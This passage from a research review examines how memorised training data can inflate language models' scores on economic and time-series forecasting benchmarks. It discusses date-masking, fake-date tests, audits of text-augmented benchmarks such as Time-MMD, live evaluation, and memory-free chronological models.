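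- gasoline prices, the S&P 500, unemployment and inflation
- mortgage rates and the Federal Reserve's policy rate
- Covid cases and deaths, from 2020 on
- up to 15 economic stories from the front page of The New York Times
- the president in office

The researchers showed the model a snapshot for each of the 147 months from July 2014 to September 2026 and asked which month the snapshot came from. The model named the exact month in 81 percent of queries and came within one month for 99 percent of the months. It missed by more than one month only for August and September 2026, which were probably too recent to be in its training data.

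The amount of information in each snapshot better explains the difference from KTD-FIN. An easier target doesn't explain it, since a random guess would find the right month less than 1 percent of the time. Suppose 14 of the 147 months share a particular policy rate, and only one in ten of those also has the right gasoline price. These two figures narrow the choice to about one month before the model uses the S&P 500 or any of the headlines.

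These are also some of the most widely repeated figures in the world. The recent share prices of an unnamed Chinese company may be just as distinctive, but hardly anyone writes about them, so a model has little chance to learn when they occurred. GPT-4o recalls the S&P 500 much better than small companies' share prices, which fits this explanation.

The headlines alone may have been enough to reveal the date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o each day's front-page headlines from The Wall Street Journal, about nine a day, and it identified the month and year 90 percent of the time for dates before its cutoff. ConsumerSim did not test the figures and headlines separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

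#### Testing whether the forecasts used this memory

As mentioned earlier, the researchers found no significant sign that the forecasts shared gpt-6-luna's recall errors. They tested this by fitting the equation

predicted change = *a* + *b* × actual change + *c* × recall error

where the recall error is how far the model was from the official index when asked for its level directly. If the forecasts shared these errors, *c* would differ clearly from zero. The estimate was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.12 (p = 0.31), which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.37 to 0.11. The forecasts therefore can't have taken over most of the recall error, although a small share is possible.

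However, this regression can detect only inaccurate memories. Each simulated household compares two snapshots taken 30 days apart and judges which is better. If the model recognises March and April 2020 and remembers that confidence collapsed, its households would judge April worse, and the forecast would correctly show a fall. This accuracy would be captured by *b*, which also captures real forecasting skill. The non-significant *c* is therefore consistent with a model that doesn't use its memory, but also with one that remembers which way confidence moved and not the exact level.

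A survey conducted after the model's knowledge cutoff avoids this problem, because the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The researchers questioned 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026 and predicted how their confidence would change, using only their first answers and later public news. Across 14 pairs of groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, the predicted and actual changes in the gaps between groups had a correlation of 0.93. This fell to 0.77 without the three comparisons based on political party. Predictions for individuals were much weaker, with a correlation of 0.09 after controlling for their initial confidence. At least the group predictions show some ability to forecast, but they don't show how much memory contributed to the forecasts for earlier years.

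### Changing the date instead of hiding it

Hiding the date won't help if a model recognises the period from the numbers alone. Another approach is to keep the numbers and give them a false date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether the false date changes a model's forecasts when it shouldn't.

In one example, the prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005 and supplies the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0 percent), GDP growth (3.6 percent) and inflation (3.5 percent). It asks for the interest rate a year later and tells the model not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and instruction, but gives the date as 15 February 2030 and asks for a forecast for February 2031.

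A model that follows the instruction uses only the three figures, so its forecasts should be the same for 2005 and 2030. If its forecast for 2005 differs, it may be using memorised information about the years after 2002.

Models vary from one run to the next, so Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts for each prompt and compared the distributions for the real and fake dates. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative shares. For example, if 70 of the real-date forecasts are 4 percent or lower but only 40 of the fake-date forecasts are, the gap at that point is 0.30. They then shuffled the real and fake labels 10,000 times to see how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance.

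A second test moves the permitted knowledge forward to the real forecast date:

| | Real date in the prompt | Fake date in the prompt | Use no knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | May 2005 | February 2030 | May 2002 |
| Second test | May 2005 | February 2030 | May 2005 |

In the second test, a model may legitimately draw on a lot of information about the economy of early 2005, such as what central bankers had been saying, but nothing comparable about early 2030. A difference between the forecasts could therefore come from this extra context as well as from look-ahead. Eliseev and Seleznev treat the extra context as a bias too, because it won't be available when the model forecasts the real future. Past accuracy would then be a poor guide to future accuracy even without look-ahead.

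They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, three open models from 2025 that answer without a long reasoning stage. The forecasts covered interest rates, inflation and GDP growth at 80 dates from 2005 to 2025. None of the models passed either test.

Kimi-K2's answer to the 2005 example shows that a model's explanation is not enough to tell whether it reasoned or remembered the answer. It forecast a rate of 5.0 percent for May 2006, which was exactly right. Its explanation, which used only history from before 2002, was that the Federal Reserve usually raises rates in quarter-point steps and would do so at all eight meetings that year. This argument is sensible, but a model that remembered the answer could have produced the same one.

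#### What a failed test means

A model could also fail because it treats 2030 differently for reasons unrelated to memory, such as expecting interest rates in the 2030s to be generally higher or lower. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by allowing knowledge up to August 2025 and repeating the same figures with different dates up to 2035. The forecasts still varied somewhat with the date, but usually much less than between the real and fake dates. Look-ahead is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the difference in the first test, though perhaps not all.

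Evaluators who use the test also need to correct for the number of comparisons. With 80 dates and three indicators, the test makes 240 comparisons per model, and even a model with no bias would fail about 12 of them at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Passing would not prove that a model had made its forecasts without using memorised data either. The model might match the three figures to May 2005 despite the false date and use the same memorised data in both sets of forecasts. That seems unlikely with three rounded figures, but it would be a serious problem with a snapshot as detailed as ConsumerSim's.

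### What masking takes away

An analyst in 2018 would have known that Apple sells phones and depends on Chinese customers. Hiding Apple's name stops a model from using this knowledge, as well as any memory of how the share price moved later. If the model's forecasts then get worse, the evaluator can't tell how much of the decline comes from losing each one.

Restoring useful details to anonymised text can reveal the company's name again. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a report of weak demand at an unnamed company is too vague to help much with a forecast. If the text adds that the company makes smartphones and that demand was weak in China in late 2018, it almost certainly identifies Apple.

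As a compromise, the researchers rewrote headlines as general economic statements. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a sentence about a firm that might increase its revenue by reaching new customers in another country. GPT-4o used these statements to predict whether the shares of seven large technology companies would rise or fall that day. It was right 51 to 58 percent of the time, excluding cases where it made no prediction. It still identified the company in 46 percent of the cases about Apple, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about Nvidia. The Apple result may reflect a tendency to guess "Apple", since GPT-4o also identified Apple correctly 39 percent of the time for news after its training cutoff.

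*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) measures how much names affect a model's answers, without assuming that the answers are better with or without them. In one test, a model ranked the 20 best-value shares among about 500 large American companies, using financial ratios such as price to earnings. Over five runs, replacing the tickers with codes changed an average of 7 of the 20 choices. Some of these changes could be variation between runs, which an evaluator could measure by running the version with real tickers twice.

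A medical example from the same paper shows more clearly that masking can remove useful knowledge. Cuccarese gave a model data on 100 genes and asked it to rank them as targets for colorectal cancer drugs. The model ranked KRAS first when the gene was named and fifth when a code replaced the name. With the name visible, it mentioned that drugs acting on KRAS already exist, which is true and relevant to choosing a target but was not in the supplied data. An evaluator testing whether the model can rank genes from the data should hide the names, but a laboratory looking for the best candidates probably shouldn't.

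Poor results on masked data are particularly hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the masking may have removed something essential. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore accept masking as a solution only if the model can't use knowledge of later events but still does better than chance. Testing human analysts on the same masked data could provide a useful comparison. If they did well and the model did badly, the missing information would not explain the difference.

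### Restoring the names in SocietyBench

Memory doesn't always affect forecasts much. For *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) turned five real events, including the dispute over a US TikTok ban and the rise in US tariffs, into timelines of news and public opinion. They replaced all the names and shifted all the dates in each timeline by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. Six models then read each timeline up to a certain date and estimated the probability of later developments.

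The calibration score for these estimates is

100 × (1 − weighted average of |*p* − *y*|)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave and *y* is 1 if the development happened and 0 if it did not. A model that always answers 50 percent scores 50. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 75.3 on average across the five events.

When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the calibration score rose by only 1.0 point on average, meaning the models' probabilities were one percentage point closer to what happened. If the models had relied mainly on memory, the real names should have helped far more.

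The type of question may explain why it mattered so little. Many questions are about whether a particular development will happen within a particular period, and a model may not recall that even if it can recall the general course of the tariff dispute. By contrast, the closing value of the S&P 500 on a given day is a single number that many sources repeat. Some of the events may also be too recent to appear much in the training data of all six models.

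The small difference is less reassuring if the models could recognise the events despite the invented names, because restoring the real names would then tell them little. Wang and colleagues had three language models try to identify each masked event, and released a timeline only when none could confidently name the event. But their rule allowed events whose general type was recognisable, and there have probably been few disputes over the forced sale of a foreign-owned video app, so a model might identify one from that description alone. Asking the six forecasting models to name each event would show whether they recognised it.

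SocietyBench also asks for the dates of later developments, and here the shifted calendar gives some extra protection because a model that answers with the true date from memory will be wrong. Wang and colleagues confirmed that answers on the real calendar would score very badly. But every date in a timeline moves by the same amount, so a model that recognised the event could still work out the shift. If it remembered that an announcement came on 2 April and the timeline put it on 12 June, it could add 71 days to every other date it remembered.

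## Forecasting benchmarks that pair public series with text

In another kind of forecasting test, a model receives past values of a public series and related text, such as news summaries or official reports, and predicts the next values. In *TiMi*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) supplied eight values from each monthly series, such as US unemployment, and asked for the next 6, 8, 10 or 12. If forecasts are better with the text than without it, researchers usually conclude that the model used the text.

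That conclusion can be wrong if the model remembers the data, because a report about layoffs in spring 2020 identifies the period almost as clearly as a date would. The improvement can also come from something unrelated to memory or the text's meaning, as seems to have happened in Time-MMD, a widely used benchmark of this kind.

### Unemployment and trade in Time-MMD

*Time-MMD* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) pairs series from nine domains with text. Two of the series are official economic statistics: the monthly US trade balance from 1989 (the "Economy" domain) and the monthly US unemployment rate from 1950 ("Social Good"). Other series include gasoline prices, flu cases and federal disaster grants.

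The text comes from official reports and web searches. For unemployment, the researchers used BLS's monthly press releases, its annual reports on race and ethnicity in the labour force, and searches for "unemployment rate" and "employment situation". For trade, they used two monthly Census Bureau reports and searches for "international trade balance". They collected the top ten Google results for each week from 1980 on, but only about 17 percent of the results were relevant to either series. They used Llama-3-70B to discard the irrelevant material, summarise the rest, and separate facts from predictions. In a hand check of 100 samples, 8 of the 127 extracted facts were invented, although Llama had labelled 5 of them as its own.

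Separating out the predictions matters because official reports and news stories often contain forecasts. If the text says that economists expect unemployment of 4.3 percent next month, a model can score well by copying that number, and the score then measures the economists' skill. Web searches can also return text written after the forecast date. *Fidel-TS* (2025) calls this temporal leakage and also warns about description leakage, where the text describes the movement the model has to predict. Neither problem requires memorisation. If a page filed under March 2020 already mentions the record rise in unemployment in April, a model can take the answer from the text.

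Liu and colleagues combined twelve forecasting models with a language model that processed the text. Across more than 1,000 experiments, adding the text reduced the mean squared error by over 15 percent on average, and it helped in 95 percent of cases. Surprisingly, the choice of language model made no clear difference, and BERT, an older and smaller model, did about as well as Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method may not make full use of the larger models, but it is also possible that the meaning of the text hardly mattered.

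### Replacing the text with irrelevant text

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics or Structure?*, tested that possibility on three systems. MM-TSFlib is the software released with Time-MMD, and TATS and AURORA are later systems that reported gains on the same benchmark. All three use BERT or GPT-2, another small and old language model, to turn the text into numbers for a forecasting model. The auditors left the series alone and replaced the text with one of the following:

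- nothing at all
- the same sentence in every row, "Time series data point."
- real text from another date in the same domain
- real text from another domain, so that the trade balance came with flu reports
- a sentence that listed the actual future values

They retrained MM-TSFlib and TATS on each version, using eight forecasting models with each system. AURORA needs no retraining. The table gives the change in mean squared error compared with the original text, so a positive number means worse forecasts.

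| Text supplied | MM-TSFlib | TATS | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.05% | 0.00% | +0.02% |
| Same sentence everywhere | +0.16% | 0.00% | +0.03% |
| Wrong date | −0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wrong domain | −0.03% | 0.00% | −0.01% |
| Actual future values | −0.14% | 0.00% | +0.02% |
| Text component switched off | +1.87% | +7.54% | 0.00% |

Switching off the text component in MM-TSFlib and TATS made forecasts worse, but the component helps just as much when the text is irrelevant or missing. If flu reports improve a trade forecast as much as trade reports do, the improvement can't come from the trade information in the reports. The usual comparison, with the component on and off, would not have shown this.

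The result for the actual future values is weaker evidence than it appears, because BERT and GPT-2 split numbers into fragments and represent their size poorly. A system could respond to language and still fail to use an answer given as numbers. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected" would be a fairer test.

A bigger problem is that one series dominates the averages. AURORA's error on disaster grants was 72.7, while its error on every other domain was below 2. Disaster grants therefore account for about 94 percent of its average error, and large changes in the unemployment forecasts would barely change that average.

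The audit's separate results for each domain are more useful here. In MM-TSFlib, removing the text changed the unemployment error by between −3.3 and +0.3 percent, depending on the forecasting model, and lowered it slightly on average. For the trade balance, the changes ranged from −4.0 to +10.8 percent, averaging about +2.4. The trade text may help a little, although the most accurate forecasting model for trade did slightly better without it, and another model's error fell by 12.8 percent when it got flu reports instead. The trade errors were also very small, so random variation between training runs can produce large percentage changes. The evidence that the text does nothing is therefore strong for unemployment and somewhat weaker for trade.

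### A forecast supplied alongside the text

Sridhar and colleagues traced the gain in MM-TSFlib and TATS to a column of numbers in the Time-MMD files. A language model had produced this column by forecasting each value from earlier values of the series, and the result is close to a running average. Both systems mix these ready-made forecasts into their own:

- TATS forecast = 0.5 × trained model + 0.5 × ready-made forecast
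- MM-TSFlib forecast = 0.9 × trained model + 0.1 × (text output + ready-made forecast)

Suppose the trained model in TATS predicts unemployment of 4.6 percent and the ready-made forecast is 4.2 percent. TATS then predicts 4.4 percent, regardless of the text. Switching off the "text" component also removes the ready-made forecast, so the prediction returns to 4.6 percent. If the true rate is 4.4 percent, the text appears to have improved the prediction.

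To separate the effect of the text from that of the ready-made forecasts, the auditors kept the text in MM-TSFlib but set the forecasts to zero. The error rose by 1.52 percent, nearly as much as the 1.87 percent from switching off the whole component. The same check is harder to interpret in TATS, because replacing half of the forecast with zero distorts its scale. The auditors also found that a bug in TATS's released code had stopped the part that processes the text from learning. After they fixed it, the text still made no difference.

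Since a language model wrote the ready-made forecasts, they could contain recalled figures. That seems unlikely for unemployment. Half of each TATS forecast comes from the ready-made forecast, so accurate recalled figures would have greatly reduced the error, but five of the eight forecasting models did better on unemployment without it. On trade, all eight models had errors at least 60 percent higher without it, which either a running average or recall could explain.

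The audit covers only systems with small, old language models. Newer systems such as TiMi already use larger ones, and a stronger model might make use of the same text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, which has the same first author as Time-MMD. They replaced Time-MMD's text with more detailed descriptions of events and gave both versions to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its error was 7.3 percent lower with the new text, so the content of the text evidently affected its forecasts.

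Time-MMD's series end in May 2024, before Gemini 2.0 Flash's knowledge cutoff of June 2024. Detailed descriptions of events may have helped the model work out the date and recall what happened next. An experiment on data from before the cutoff can't distinguish this recall from better reading of the supplied text.

### Splitting results at the knowledge cutoff

The same paper introduces TimesX, a benchmark that deals with this problem by dating all its data and scoring models on periods after their cutoffs. Its 190 series cover weekly Google search interest in various topics, daily commodity prices and daily exchange rates. None of them is an official statistic. A model gets 96 past values and some text, and predicts the next 12.

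To measure how much an earlier test period would understate the models' errors, the researchers compared errors before and after June 2024 on the 120 search series. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 have cutoffs in that month. TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 are time-series models, which learn from numbers alone, and their developers' descriptions of the training data rule out exposure to either period. The error measure compares a model's errors with those of a simple rule that repeats the value from one season earlier.

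| Model | Type | Error before June 2024 | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 | +15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12.4% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Time-series model | 0.563 | 0.573 | +1.8% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Time-series model | 0.691 | 0.696 | +0.7% |

(The paper prints 14.81 percent for Gemini, but its own error figures give 15.6.)

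The split changes which model looks best. Gemini was ahead of TimesFM-2.5 before the cutoff and behind it afterwards.

The two time-series models have no memory of either period, and their errors hardly grew after June 2024. If the language models' errors had grown simply because search interest became harder to predict, the time-series models should have got noticeably worse too. Gemini's error grew by a factor of 1.156 and TimesFM's by 1.018. Dividing the first by the second leaves an increase of about 13.5 percent that a harder period doesn't explain. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation leaves about 10 percent.

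Later periods can be harder to forecast. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues, 2026) extended TimesX to March 2026. TimesFM-2.5's error was 35 percent below the seasonal rule's in the original benchmark, but only 16 percent below it on the new data from September 2025 onward. Some of this decline may come from a different mix of series, but memory can't explain it. An evaluator who had tested only language models might have attributed the whole decline to lost recall.

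#### What the time-series models do not rule out

The time-series models take no text as input, so if the news after June 2024 were less informative about search interest, only the language models' forecasts would get worse. Running the language models without text in both periods would test for this.

A language model's general knowledge also goes out of date. A model that has never heard of a new phone or film will be worse at predicting searches for it, even if it never recalled any outcomes from the earlier period. Lost recall should do most of its damage soon after the cutoff, while outdated knowledge should make errors grow month by month. The two effects may be hard to tell apart in practice, because models also seem to remember the last months before their cutoff less well.

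Both language models have the same cutoff, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the cutoff from anything else that changed in June 2024. Adding a model with a later cutoff would help, because its error should also rise later if memory is the cause.

Even if memory is the cause, the models may have recalled events, such as a film's release, and inferred the rise in searches. That seems more likely than recalling the index values themselves, because weekly search indices don't appear in press releases and news stories the way unemployment figures do. For official statistics that models can recall almost exactly, the gap at the cutoff could be much larger. Evaluators would also have to watch for models that decline to answer about recent months, since excluding those refusals would change which months they compare.

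#### Keeping the test period recent

The main TimesX results use only forecasts that start in July 2024 or later. New models with later cutoffs will have that period in their training data, so the researchers automated the collection of new series and text and plan to update the benchmark every three months. Collecting events for each three-month period costs about $0.70 per series.

The text needs correct dates as well. The software searches only within fixed date limits, and other steps check each event against its sources. In a hand check of 50 events, 47 had exactly the right date, two had a date that was too late, and one had a date that was too early. Early dates are the more serious error because they could show the model events that had not yet happened at the time of the forecast, while late dates only withhold information from it.

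On the extended data, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than all three time-series models without special guidance. Mombaerts and colleagues then had another model study past mistakes and write about 900 words of forecasting advice. With this advice, Llama did better than the time-series models, and removing the news did not hurt its forecasts. The researchers think the advice may already have included the useful lessons from the news. Good results on a benchmark with text are therefore not evidence that the model needed the text.

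### Recent local unemployment rates in Context is Key

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) presents 71 forecasting tasks, written by hand so that a good forecast would require the text. Three of the tasks use official economic data, drawn from 1,769 monthly unemployment series for US states and counties on FRED. The researchers left these figures unchanged and used data from 2024, after the cutoffs of the models they tested. Using local series probably also limits memorisation, since few news stories repeat the unemployment rate of a particular county.

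They made small changes to older data, moving the dates of some solar and cloud measurements by one day and adding random noise to electricity use, solar power and cash withdrawals. They used such changes sparingly, partly because moving a series can put its holidays on the wrong dates.

The noise prevents exact matches but is too small to remove the benefit of memory. Its standard deviation is 3 percent of that of the series, so if daily withdrawals typically vary by 100 around their average, the noise is typically about 3. A model that recalled the original figures perfectly would therefore miss the altered ones by about 3, a far smaller error than a forecast made without recall could achieve.

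Some tasks change the data much more. In one, the text says that a cash machine will be out of service for part of the forecast period, and the researchers set withdrawals to zero for those days. A model that recalled the real withdrawals would be wrong, as in an altered-data test. The text nearly gives the answer, which is acceptable because the task tests whether a model can apply what it reads. Llama-3.1-405B's error was 67.1 percent lower with the text.

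Good results on tasks that describe future events may be weak evidence of skill at ordinary forecasting, where nobody supplies such specific hints. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far ahead of TimesFM-2.5 on tasks of this kind from Context is Key, but slightly behind it on TimesX. Liu and colleagues conclude that Context is Key favours models that are good at following instructions.

The protection from using 2024 data also weakens as newer models are released. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, ran the same benchmark on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and described its tasks as designed to limit memorisation. The tasks did limit it for the original models, but the training data of these newer ones probably include much of 2024. This affects 17 of the 71 tasks, because the three unemployment tasks, 11 traffic tasks and 3 physics tasks depend on recent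 dates. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain about memorisation without data that nobody has published.

### Waiting for unpublished figures

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* introduces LiveMacroEval, a benchmark that tests models on figures that haven't been published yet. It covers 16 US indicators, including unemployment, inflation and GDP. In a six-month test, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, all with web search, estimated each figure every hour from the last week of the month in question until the official release.

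In a live test, no model can recall the target figure because the agency hasn't published it, so the evaluator doesn't need to hide names or alter values. A live test also automatically uses the current vintage of the data, which is what a forecaster would have at the time. In a test on past data, the supplied history may include revisions published years later.

The researchers let the models continue estimating for five days after each release, and the estimates moved to the official figure. Web search can therefore spoil a test on past data even if the model remembers nothing.

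Live testing doesn't prevent a model from copying someone else's forecast. Before each release, economists publish predictions, and several regional Federal Reserve banks publish running estimates. A model with web search could find and repeat these, much as TATS used the ready-made forecasts in Time-MMD.

This matters for the main result, which is that GPT-5 tied with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of economists. The score depends on how well a model's estimates predict the movement in share prices around each release:

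score = (*C* − *M*)/(*C* + *M*)

Here *M* is the total squared error in predicting share prices from the model's estimates, and *C* is the corresponding error for the consensus. A model that copied the consensus would have *M* = *C* and score zero. A model could also score close to zero by making different errors of about the same size. The researchers ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it.

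Share prices are a noisy way to judge the estimates. Suppose surprises in economic releases explain 20 percent of price movements. Even a model that knew every figure in advance would leave 80 percent of *C* unexplained, and its score would be only (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. A score near zero is therefore only a rough measure of how close a model came to the economists. The researchers also report the errors in the estimates themselves, which are easier to interpret.

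The main drawback of live testing is how long it takes. A six-month test covers only about six releases of each monthly indicator. The hourly estimates don't add much to that sample, because hundreds of them may concern the same release, and one unexpected figure can make them all wrong. Models are also hard to compare fairly unless they run at the same time. By the time the results appeared in August 2026, GPT-5 was about a year old. A newer model can't repeat the test under the same conditions, because the figures are now public and may be in its training data.

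## A comparison with models trained only on earlier text

Evaluators can avoid the long wait of a live test by comparing two models on the same past data, an ordinary one and a memory-free one that was trained only on text from before the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* makes this comparison with 429 statements and minutes that the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, released between 2000 and 2026. Given a 2021 statement, an ordinary model might predict that inflation is about to rise either by inferring it from the text or by recalling from its training data that inflation rose in 2022.

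### One model for each year

The main memory-free models are the ChronoGPT family. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained the first model on text published before 2000. They then kept training it on each year's new text and saved a copy, or checkpoint, for every year from 1999 to 2024.

Models also need example questions and answers to learn to follow instructions, and people or modern models wrote most of these examples recently. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 screen the examples and kept only those it classified, with full confidence, as containing nothing from after 1999. To check for leaks, they asked the checkpoints to complete a list of US presidents. In 73 attempts, no checkpoint named the winner of an election held after its cutoff. The 2016 checkpoint,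 for example, named Martin Luther King as the president who took office in 2017. This is only limited evidence that nothing leaked, because the checkpoints also missed 16 of the 83 presidents they could have known.

Wrong dates can also let later text into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that the recorded date of a journal is sometimes the year the journal began, so volumes printed much later can pass a date filter. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using the date a web crawler collected each page, since a page collected in 2015 can't contain text from 2016. They trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024.

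*Reading or Remembering?* gives each document to the ChronoGPT checkpoint whose training text ends the previous December. A statement from June 2021, for example, goes to the 2020 checkpoint. Together, the 26 checkpoints form a matched memory-free reader. The researchers compared it with seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all released in 2024. They also ran the 2024 checkpoint on every document. It has the same design and size as the matched reader, about 1.55 billion parameters, but its training text could have included nearly all the outcomes.

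### GDP growth from the date alone

The researchers first tested what the models knew without any document, using a version of the date-only question from Gao and colleagues. For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they asked whether annualised US GDP growth at first release was above or below 2 percent. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to "above" and "below".

They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen strong quarter than for a randomly chosen weak one. A perfect model scores 1, and random answers score 0.5 on average.

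A model can score above 0.5 without having memorised the outcomes, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for detecting memory. The matched reader scored 0.48, but the 2011 checkpoint scored 0.64 when it answered every question. This checkpoint could have seen the outcomes of 47 of the 100 quarters, and it scored 0.59 on the other 53. The 2015 and 2019 checkpoints scored 0.66 and 0.70 on quarters they could not have seen, although these scores come from only 37 and 21 quarters.

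A made-up example shows how a model can beat 0.5 without knowing any outcomes. Suppose the earlier 50 quarters contain 20 strong ones and the later 50 contain 30. A model leans slightly more towards "above" for every later date, perhaps because it associates recent years with prosperity. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a strong quarter with a weak one. The model ranks 900 pairs correctly (strong late, weak early) and 400 wrongly (strong early, weak late). The remaining 1,200 are ties, which count as half. Its AUC is therefore

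(900 + 600)/2,500 = 0.60

A model that leaned the other way would score 0.40. DatedGPT's 2020 checkpoint did even worse in the real test, with 0.36.

The words "first" to "fourth" in the question had a similar effect. When the researchers compared only quarters of the same year, three ChronoGPT checkpoints scored between 0.70 and 0.73. Subtracting each checkpoint's average answer for each of the four words lowered the scores to between 0.52 and 0.61.

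They also gave the models the date of an interest-rate change and asked whether the committee had raised or lowered rates. A matched reader built from DatedGPT scored 0.79 on 31 changes that it could not have known about. A rule that repeated the direction of the last change before the year began scored only 0.54, and the researchers don't know why the reader scored so high. Modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95, but the researchers drew no conclusion from these scores. Without the memory-free models, an evaluator would probably have reported strong memory of interest-rate decisions.

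### Modern models against memory-free ones

The table gives the results for the GDP question. The last column covers only 2012 to 2024, years whose outcomes could not have been in the 2011 checkpoint's training data.

| Model | AUC, all quarters | Advantage over matched reader | Advantage over 2024 checkpoint | AUC, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, matched reader | 0.48 | – | −0.15 | 0.53 |
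| ChronoGPT, 2011 checkpoint | 0.64 | +0.15 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 checkpoint | 0.64 | +0.15 | – | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | +0.17 | +0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | +0.28 | +0.12 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | +0.31 | +0.16 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | +0.31 | +0.16 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 | +0.30 | +0.14 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.75 | +0.27 | +0.11 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | +0.35 | +0.19 | 0.77 |

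Six of the seven modern models were significantly better than the matched reader, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

The matched reader may be too easy to beat. It switches to a different checkpoint every January, and if some checkpoints lean more towards "above" than others, the switching adds noise to its ranking of the quarters. The 2011 checkpoint doesn't have this problem. The same six modern models beat it by 0.08 to 0.17 on the 2012–2024 quarters, a much smaller advantage and a rather uncertain one with so few quarters. I therefore think the larger models probably use memory, but how much is poorly measured.

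The training data of both the modern models and the 2024 checkpoint could have included the outcomes, so comparing them tests whether the modern models, most of which are larger, memorised more than a small model did. Four of the seven modern models had a significant advantage when tested separately, but none did after the correction. The 2024 checkpoint's advantage over the matched reader was not significant either, so it is unclear whether the small model memorised anything.

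The researchers also compared each small model's scores on quarters it could have seen with its scores on quarters it could not. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and none was statistically significant. Because the two sets of quarters come from different eras, the researchers then compared successive checkpoints on the same quarters. Each of these comparisons had only 16 to 20 quarters, and the narrowest confidence interval was 0.61 wide on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

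The modern models seem to have memorised which years had strong growth, but there is little evidence that they have memorised which quarters did. Within a single year, after the adjustment for quarter words, they scored between 0.53 and 0.62, and none of these scores was significantly better than guessing. This fits the smoothed GDP figures that the Federal Reserve researchers got from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result could also be due to a lack of data, because few years contain both strong and weak quarters.

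### Scores meant to detect training text

Another approach is to test whether a model was trained on a particular document. Membership scores are used to infer this from how well the model predicts the text. Min-K%, for example, averages the log-probabilities of the 20 percent of tokens that the model rated least likely. Text the model has trained on should contain fewer very unlikely tokens, so a high score is supposed to indicate that the document was in the training data.

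*Reading or Remembering?* checked this on OLMo-2, because its training text is public and searchable. The researchers searched that text for 14-word sequences from Fed documents, using only sequences that had not appeared in an earlier Fed document. They found matches for 68 percent of the documents released up to 2021 and for none released in 2023 or later. The latest document with a match was a statement from 2 November 2022.

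Min-K% separated documents that the search found from those it did not with an AUC of 0.77, but among documents of the same type and year the AUC was 0.54, which is not significantly better than chance. The higher figure probably reflects differences between statements and minutes. The search found almost all the statements (183 of 189 up to 2022) and far fewer of the minutes (69 of 183), and Min-K% was even better at separating statements from minutes (0.83 for OLMo-2-7B). Statements repeat whole sentences from one meeting to the next, which probably makes even a new one easy to predict. Because so few statements were missing from the training text, the comparison within type and year depends mostly on the minutes, so a weak signal is still possible.

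The era of a document also affected the scores. The researchers used four ChronoGPT checkpoints to compare documents from before and after each cutoff. A simpler score, the average log-probability of the whole text, usually ranked the earlier documents as less familiar than the later ones, even though only the earlier documents could have been in the training data. The researchers attribute this to changes in the Fed's language over the decades.

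This weakness was already known. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) warned against accidental differences between the seen and unseen texts in such tests, and *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that Min-K% separated texts by period rather than by membership. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr beat the best published membership scores on eight test sets without using a model. On one set of Wikipedia articles, checking the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3 percent of the older articles, which counted as training text, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the newer ones. The best membership score identified 43.2 percent at the same error rate.

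*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. With this matching, the best of 18 methods averaged an AUC of only 0.68. Without it, on a collection of mathematical web pages, one method's AUC rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31, so the bias from unmatched texts can raise or lower scores. Membership scores were more useful on specially written maths problems, where the better methods averaged 0.86, than on everything else, where they averaged 0.59.

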